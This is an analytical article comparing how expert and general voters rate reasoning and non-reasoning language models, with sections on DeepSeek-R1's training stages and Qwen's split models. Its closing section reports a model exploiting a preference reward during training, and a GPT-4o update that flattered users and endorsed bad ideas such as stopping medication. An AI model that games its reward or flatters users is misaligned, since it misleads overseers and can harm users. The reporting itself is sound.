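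GPT-5 lost to humans mainly because of formatting errors, such as the stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Telling the model to inspect its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Poor formatting therefore loses a reasoning model votes even when the judges are professionals with an hour to spend.

OpenAI ran this test and included its own models, but a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, did best overall, matching or beating the human's work 47.6% of the time. The grading was meant to be blind, but some graders may have guessed which work came from a machine because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

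### Questions that need sources

The advantage of reasoning models also depends on the request when people use chatbots to look things up. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. The voters were ordinary visitors to Arena's site, so the study covers specialized questions more than specialist judgments. Reasoning models generally did better, though one of the top three, Perplexity's sonar-pro-high, is not a reasoning model.

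The researchers also scored the models separately on factual prompts and on all other prompts. Factual prompts ask for a fact or a summary of facts from several sources. The others ask for things such as analysis, recommendations, instructions and creative writing. The table shows the reasoning model's lead in points for three pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same developer.

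| Reasoning model and counterpart | Factual prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| sonar-reasoning-pro-high and sonar-pro-high | 51 | −2 |
| sonar-reasoning and sonar | 20 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 24 |

All three reasoning models lead by more on factual prompts than on other prompts. In the first pair, the reasoning model's expected win rate is 57% on factual prompts and almost exactly 50% on the others. The difference for the second pair is small enough to be due to chance. In the third pair, the models also differ in age, with Gemini 2.5 Flash being newer.

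These results fit the idea that reasoning helps most when an answer can be right or wrong. They match OpenAI's 2024 finding less closely, because the "other" group mixes creative requests with analysis and technical troubleshooting, where one would expect reasoning models to do well.

Search Arena's voters may also have underrated reasoning models. They preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims. Reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar non-reasoning models, apparently because they discarded irrelevant ones. Readers who opened the links might value this filtering more than these voters did.

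For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to judge answers to questions about scientific literature. Both models in a comparison receive the same 30 excerpts from papers, and software removes most formatting from their answers. After 20,832 votes on 47 models, o3, the Claude 4.1 models and GPT-5 ranked highest, although o3 and GPT-5 ranked near the bottom on Showdown.

SciArena's readers know more about the subject than Showdown's, but SciArena also standardizes formatting, which removes a disadvantage o3 had on Showdown. Either difference could explain the change in o3's rank. SciArena runs Claude only with thinking on, so its results cannot show whether thinking helped.

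### Doctors

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians ask their own medical questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes. Most of the clinicians were doctors, and 62% had at least five years of licensed experience.

The specialists preferred OpenAI's non-reasoning model but Google's reasoning model. GPT-4o led the reasoning model o1 by 122 points (1,103 to 981), and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led its non-reasoning counterpart, Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 121 (1,128 to 1,007). Each lead corresponds to winning about two-thirds of votes. The margin of error on each lead is roughly ±60 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

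Style explains part of Google's result. In a supplementary set of ratings, which differ slightly from the main ones, adjusting for length, formatting and citations reduces the Gemini thinking model's lead from 108 points to 70. The margin of error is about ±73, so the remaining lead could be due to chance. The same adjustment reduces GPT-4o's lead over o1 only from 132 points to 116, so clinicians' preference for GPT-4o was mostly not due to length or formatting.

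The clinicians' comments suggest that they valued different things in answers to different kinds of request. They gave a reason for 153 of their votes. Depth and detail accounted for about a third of the reasons and accuracy for about a fifth. For requests about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned clarity and presentation, so a more accurate model might win few extra votes there. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could prefer an answer that is persuasive but wrong. Since each clinician judged only answers to their own questions, the study cannot measure agreement between judges.

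A small study of patient education, *Large Language Models for Patient Education in Cardiovascular Imaging*, favored o1 instead. Two radiologists scored answers from GPT-4o, o1 and a DeepSeek model, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o did worst overall. The study describes the other two models' answers as more expressive and patient-centered, which is not how people usually characterize reasoning models. The radiologists' agreement was moderate, and slightly higher for GPT-4o, perhaps because its more neutral answers were easier to score consistently. With so few judges, this result is much weaker evidence than MedArena's, but it suggests that doctors don't always find o1 worse at explaining.

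### Teachers

Google's LearnLM Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, compared models as tutors. In 1,333 blind match-ups, 189 educators played students and talked to two models in turn. Then 206 educators and experts in teaching reviewed the conversations and chose the better tutor, with about three reviewers for each match-up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, came first. ChatGPT-4o, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, came second. Two other reasoning models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, tied for third, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came last.

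Excluding ties, the teachers chose Gemini over ChatGPT-4o 61.0% of the time, over o3 74.2% and over the older GPT-4o 81.8%. With Gemini as the common opponent, the rating formula puts ChatGPT-4o about 106 points above o3, and o3 about 78 points above the older GPT-4o. Whether the teachers appear to prefer reasoning models therefore depends on which version of GPT-4o is compared with o3. The two versions are 183 points apart, though neither is a reasoning model. This gap makes it more plausible that the choice of version affected OpenAI's 2024 results for writing.

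Gemini's win is weak evidence that reasoning helped. Google ran the test and had recently added the abilities of LearnLM, an experimental model for teaching, to the Gemini family. Reviewers praised Gemini for guiding students through a problem in small steps, and complained that the other models tended to give the answer. A model could learn to withhold the answer without any reasoning training.

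### Why specialists and general voters differ

Specialists sometimes agree with the public. Surge AI's writers and Showdown's users both ranked GPT-5.2 Chat above plain GPT-5.2, and reasoning models lead both Surge AI's ranking and Arena's creative-writing board. But Surge AI's writers put Gemini 3 Flash 62 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Chat, enough to win about 59% of votes, while the two tied on Showdown. The writers may have noticed weaknesses in the chat model's prose that other users missed. They also judged only writing, while Showdown's votes cover every kind of request.

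Different prompts are the most likely reason for the conflicting results on GPT-5's reasoning effort. Extra thinking may add little except delay to the conversational requests that dominate Showdown. A model has many more mistakes to catch on GDPval's day-long tasks, and GDPval's graders saw finished work, so they did not have to wait. Arena's expert prompts offer some support for this explanation, since reasoning models do relatively better on them even though the judges are ordinary site users.

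Expertise by itself may matter less than one would expect. When three experts rejudged 100 Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. GDPval's professionals agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If two judges each have a chance q of picking the better answer, and make their mistakes independently, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Ignoring ties, 71% agreement corresponds to a q of about 82%, and 68% to a q of 80%. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the Search Arena figure has a margin of error of at least ±9 points. Still, these ordinary voters were not obviously much less reliable than professionals, although Surge AI judged Arena's votes more harshly.

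Having specialists and non-specialists judge the same answers is a better way to isolate the effect of expertise. In *Evaluating Generative AI Large Language Models for Urticaria Management*, 29 dermatologists and 38 non-dermatologists rated answers about hives from DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4o. Both groups gave R1 the higher average on every measure, with the largest difference in the non-dermatologists' ratings for simplicity. The groups used partly different criteria, and because the models come from different companies, the study cannot show that reasoning made R1's answers better.

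The teaching study shows that even specialists' judgments can depend on the question they are asked. The educators who had played students rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals. When other educators read the same conversations and judged which tutor had better helped the student, they preferred Gemini. One participant thought ChatGPT-4o was a poor tutor but wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." Arena and Showdown collect votes from the people who wanted the answers, so those votes are closer to the student's view than to the teacher's.

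## How training could produce the pattern

Votes can show where people prefer reasoning models, but not why. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be right. Two are about how developers train the models, one is about how thinking affects an answer, and one is about what voters can see.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards improve only what a program can check | Better mathematics and unchanged writing | Better writing after training on verifiable rewards alone |
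| Developers give writing and tone less post-training | Writing that varies by company and release, even if mathematics doesn't | The same writing deficit at every company |
| Thinking helps only with prompts that need several steps | No gain on easy mathematics, but some on writing with many constraints | Equal gains on easy and hard prompts |
| Voters notice the benefit only where errors are visible | A gain in language tasks that votes miss | No gain even when graders have an answer key |

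Votes alone cannot separate a small benefit from a large one that people overlook. If a rater notices which answer is right only with probability v, the earlier formula for an accuracy gain of b − a becomes

win rate of the reasoning model = ½ + v × (b − a)/2

A 4-point gain in accuracy that raters always notice gives the same 52% win rate as a 20-point gain that they notice a fifth of the time. Telling the explanations apart takes evidence from training or from tests with known answers.

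### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The reasoning model R1 has the same base model as V3, so neither size nor pretraining can explain a difference between them. On 22 November 2026, R1 ranked 175th overall on Arena and V3 ranked 219th. In creative writing, they ranked 160th and 190th. R1 led by fewer places in creative writing but still ranked higher, so reasoning training does not have to make people like a model's writing less.

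This is not a pure test of verifiable rewards, because R1 also had a good deal of training on writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes an earlier experiment that comes closer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the base model, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

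1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions sampled from the stage-two model. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks.
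4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time combining verifiable rewards with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data in the third stage, so some of R1's writing skill comes from the same examples as V3's. For some tasks in this data, DeepSeek also had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer. One training example asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The poem comes after reasoning that covers the choice of an underwater setting, possible rhyme schemes and how to build up to the twist. R1 was therefore trained directly to reason before writing.

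The helpfulness reward in the fourth stage also covered creative writing and editing. To build it, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. It kept only pairs with a clear winner, and matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the set. The reward model then learned to predict V3's preferences, which may differ from those of people.

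DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table shows its accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
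| R1 after stage 4 (final) | 79.8% | 87.6% |
| V3 | 39.2% | 70.0% |

Stage two, which relied on verifiable rewards, added 15 points in mathematics and about 6 on AlpacaEval. Stage four, which introduced the helpfulness reward, added less than 2 points in mathematics and over 25 on AlpacaEval. Each kind of reward mostly improved what it measured. Before stage four, R1 was behind V3 on AlpacaEval, so voters might well have preferred V3 to a version of R1 trained without the helpfulness reward.

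R1-Zero's AlpacaEval score of 24.7% does not prove that training on verifiable rewards ruins a model's writing. The base model has no AlpacaEval score for comparison, and R1-Zero was not trained on examples of good answers. After its reasoning, R1-Zero gave only a bare final answer, and GPT-4 Turbo graded only that part.

The AlpacaEval results also overstate how much people prefer R1 to V3. R1 won 87.6% of comparisons against the same baseline that V3 beat 70.0% of the time, which implies a lead of about 190 points on the Elo scale. On Arena's overall board, scores fall by roughly two-thirds of a point per place, so R1's 44-place lead is only about 30 points, or a win rate of 54%. The two tests use different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. But DeepSeek had trained R1 to score well with one language model, so it would not be surprising if another rated its answers more highly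 than people did.

There is some evidence of benefits beyond checkable subjects. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 beat V3 on multiple-choice questions in the humanities and social sciences. This surprised DeepSeek, which suggested that long reasoning helps the model understand the question. V3 was slightly better at following precise formatting instructions, scoring 86.1% against 83.3% on IFEval, so someone who wants a letter edited to a strict length might prefer it.

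### Separate Instruct and Thinking models from Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team first built Qwen3 as one model with a switch to turn thinking on or off. In July 2025 it abandoned this approach and said it would train Instruct (non-reasoning) and Thinking models separately to get the best quality from each, as quoted in ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. The company evidently believed that training one model for both modes lowered quality.

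The table covers these models, the original DeepSeek pair and its updated releases. It shows how many places each reasoning model ranks above its non-reasoning counterpart on Arena's November boards. A minus sign means it ranks lower.

| Reasoning model and counterpart | Overall | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 44 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) and V3 (March 2025) | 39 | −4 |
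| Qwen3-235B 2507, Thinking and Instruct | −37 | −12 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, Thinking and Instruct | −23 | −19 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Thinking and Instruct | −34 | 12 |

Both DeepSeek pairs fit the 2024 pattern to some extent, since the reasoning model does relatively better overall than in creative writing. All three Qwen pairs show the reverse. The Thinking models rank well below the Instruct models overall, but are closer or ahead in creative writing. If training with verifiable rewards improved all checkable tasks and didn't affect writing, a Thinking model should never rank below its Instruct counterpart overall. Something else about Qwen's Thinking models must put voters off, such as their tone, length or formatting, but it isn't possible to tell which from the ranks.

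Separate training may have helped the Thinking model's writing. With the original Qwen3-235B, the thinking variant ranked 54 places below the non-thinking one in creative writing and 33 places below it overall. With the 2507 models, the gap in creative writing is 12 places, while the overall gap is about the same. Small differences in score can move a model many places, but if reasoning imposed a fixed penalty on writing, the gap probably wouldn't have shrunk this much in a few months.

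Qwen says that its Instruct models are markedly better aligned with user preferences on subjective and open-ended tasks. It makes a similar claim about human preferences for the Thinking model, though it recommends that model for highly complex reasoning. It does not concede a weakness in either model. According to VentureBeat's *It's Qwen's summer*, the Thinking model scored 79.7 on Arena-Hard v2, ahead of all the competitors in the comparison. As with R1, the reasoning model did better on a test judged by a language model than it has with Arena's voters.

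### A controlled study of reasoning training

The DeepSeek and Qwen models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning training. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) kept nearly everything else fixed. They had the original Qwen3-235B answer each question twice, once with thinking on and once with it off, and collected 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then trained small "student" models on one kind of answer or the other. The students were base models from the older Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used no reinforcement learning, so the study tests learning from examples of reasoning, not learning from verifiable rewards.

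The researchers tested the students on 12 benchmarks, half multiple-choice and half "open-ended", which here means only that the student has to produce an answer instead of picking one. The six open-ended benchmarks cover mathematics problems, questions about a passage, and instructions with strict formal requirements, such as avoiding commas. Some of these instructions ask for a letter or a story, but only the formal requirements count towards the score.

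Reasoning helped most on the open-ended tests and in mathematics. There, a 3-billion-parameter student trained to reason matched or nearly matched a 14-billion-parameter student that answered directly. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning helped less consistently, and direct answers remained competitive for the smallest students.

In another of their experiments, some students learned only from 300,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, students with about 1.5 billion parameters or more did better when trained on reasoning examples than on direct ones. On general open-ended tests, only the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, did better with reasoning examples. Practice in mathematical reasoning can therefore help with other subjects, at least in a big enough model. Most models on Arena are probably much larger than these students, so some carry-over to other tasks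 is quite plausible, though these tests are little evidence of whether it would improve a poem.

A large language model from Nvidia, rather than people, checked whether each student's final answer matched the reference answer or met the formal requirements. Its instructions did not cover style. The study provides good evidence about accuracy but none about preference.

The missing votes would not be hard to add, since the researchers released the paired data. People could compare letters and stories from two student models of equal size, one trained to reason and one trained to answer directly. Any difference would combine the effect of thinking with the prose style each student had learned from its teacher. Arena's voters liked that teacher's creative writing less with thinking on, so its reasoning students might have the same weakness. Training a third group of students on only the final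 answers from the teacher's thinking mode could separate the two effects.

*Scale or Reason?*, a later paper by the same team (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2026), examines when reasoning is worth the extra computing. Examples with reasoning are 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers, so a developer could use the same computing power to train a larger direct model. On most of the 18 benchmarks, the direct approach was at or near the best use of computing. Reasoning matched it only on open-ended tasks, for student models of 7 billion parameters or more. Mixing in 25% to 50% reasoning data captured most of the gain in accuracy. Reasoning training competes with other ways of improving a model, which makes it more plausible that a developer in a hurry would neglect tone.

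### Problems with more steps

The best evidence that the number of steps matters comes from puzzles, because a researcher can make a puzzle longer without changing its subject. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared R1 with V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. The non-thinking models did as well or better on simple puzzles, but the thinking models did better on puzzles of medium complexity. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles, though this result applies to models from early 2025.

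In Scale AI's votes on Claude variants, thinking similarly helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on the rest. If this explanation is right, thinking should help with a sonnet whose first letters must spell a name but not with a birthday message, which takes fewer steps to write. Arena's creative-writing board combines both kinds of request, so it should show a small average benefit, and it roughly does for Claude. Nobody seems to have published votes on writing prompts sorted by the number of constraints, which would test the explanation directly.

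The number of steps cannot explain why a reasoning model would lose, as Qwen's Thinking models do overall. A model that gains nothing from thinking about a simple request should at least tie.

### Language tasks with answer keys

If thinking makes a model better with people but voters don't notice, the benefit should still show up on tests with known answers. Some of these tests measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. This ability helps in writing a letter of apology, although a model could have it and still write badly.

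In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three of these tests to reasoning and non-reasoning models. V3 beat R1 on two of them (0.694 to 0.549 and 0.782 to 0.749) and lost the third (0.763 to 0.801). More reasoning effort also lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 on the hardest test, from 0.838 to 0.693. They conclude that long deliberation can harm social reasoning.

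A limit on the length of answers may have caused much of this harm. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it, which is about 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on the hardest test cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so R1 may often have run out of room before it could answer. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, compared with 0.558 without thinking. The model had apparently done enough thinking to answer correctly but had not been giving the answer.

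*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion, based partly on a comparison of Claude with thinking on and off. It notes that Claude with thinking off is not an untrained base model, and proposes comparing R1 with V3's base model instead. Together, the two studies leave open whether reasoning helps with theory of mind. They don't show the large, consistent gain you would expect if voters were simply overlooking an improvement.

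*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that three reasoning models (o1, o3 and R1) scored about 2 points lower on emotional support than chat models from the same families. The researchers at first concluded that reasoning training damages a model's warmth and restraint. They then switched thinking on and off in 11 models, found no effect, and withdrew the claim. The second test rules out a large effect of thinking in those 11 models, but it doesn't rule out an effect of reasoning training. The 2-point deficit could still come from training or from any other difference between the reasoning and chat models.

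### Developers' priorities

Statements from developers support the view that how well a model writes depends on what its company chooses to work on. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as separate chat and reasoning models. It explained in its launch material for developers that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is a different model from the non-reasoning one in ChatGPT, so the difference in reasoning may not be what put GPT-5 Chat 25 places above GPT-5 (High) in creative writing.

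At a town hall in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had got GPT-5.2's writing wrong. He said it had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He expected later versions to write better than GPT-4.5.

Arena's rankings fit Altman's account. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are both reasoning models, and Arena lists both at high effort. They rank 73rd and 74th in mathematics, but 83rd and 145th in creative writing on Arena's November board. Scores on that board fall by roughly three-quarters of a point per place, so the 62-place drop is a loss of about 47 points, which would lower a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 43%. These two models, released about a month apart, differ more in writing than R1 and V3 do. More reinforcement learning on code could have contributed to the decline, so reasoning training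 may have directly harmed writing even if Altman's explanation is right. But GPT-5.1's rank is evidence that OpenAI could build a reasoning model without that harm.

xAI tried the opposite priority with Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to its launch post, the company took the reinforcement learning system it had built for Grok 4 and used it to improve style, personality and helpfulness. Since no program can check these qualities, it used reasoning models as the graders. xAI reported that users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous version in about 65% of blind comparisons on live traffic.

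On Arena, Grok 4 ranks 160th overall and 123rd in creative writing, while the thinking variant of Grok 4.1 ranks 60th and 85th. The newer model may have improved in other ways, but the gain suggests that a company can make a reasoning model more popular by training it for style. It also shows that reinforcement learning is not limited to answers a program can verify, so the claim that "verifiable rewards improve only what can be checked" applies to one kind of reward, not to reasoning models in general.

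### Why votes are an imperfect target

Developers who want better writing can train a model on people's preferences, but the model can learn to win approval without improving. In one DeepSeek training run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because it found that training longer with them could lead the model to exploit the reward. DeepSeek considers writing hard to improve through reinforcement learning because nobody has a reliable way to score it.

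Real users' approval can mislead in the same way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company wrote afterward that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

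The usual tests did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. A person rating one answer may not mind a compliment, but may object after a week of them, or when the model praises a plan to stop taking medication.

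Arena's November boards do not include the withdrawn version, so its score there is unknown. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o is included and ranks 92nd in creative writing, above o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Voters may favor it because it writes well, because it is agreeable, or both. As with Meta's tuned Llama 4 entry, votes on writing are probably the most vulnerable to this problem, and a reasoning model could lose some of them by being less flattering.
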